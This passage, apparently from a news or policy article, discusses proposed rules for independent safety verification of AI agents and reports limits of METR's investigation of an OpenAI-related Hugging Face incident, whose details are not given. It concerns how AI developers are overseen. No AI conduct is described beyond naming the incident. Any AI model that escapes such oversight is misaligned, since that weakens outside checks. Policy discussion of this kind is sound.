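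None of these rules currently requires a developer to prove to an outsider that an agent is safe before using it, though the bill's review process might. Singh reports that OpenAI has backed a similar provision, for mandatory independent verification, in another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Singh also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees.

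METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why access alone may not be enough. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes would work. METR stands by its main conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some of its judgements during drafting and redaction. An evaluator with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about being invited back.
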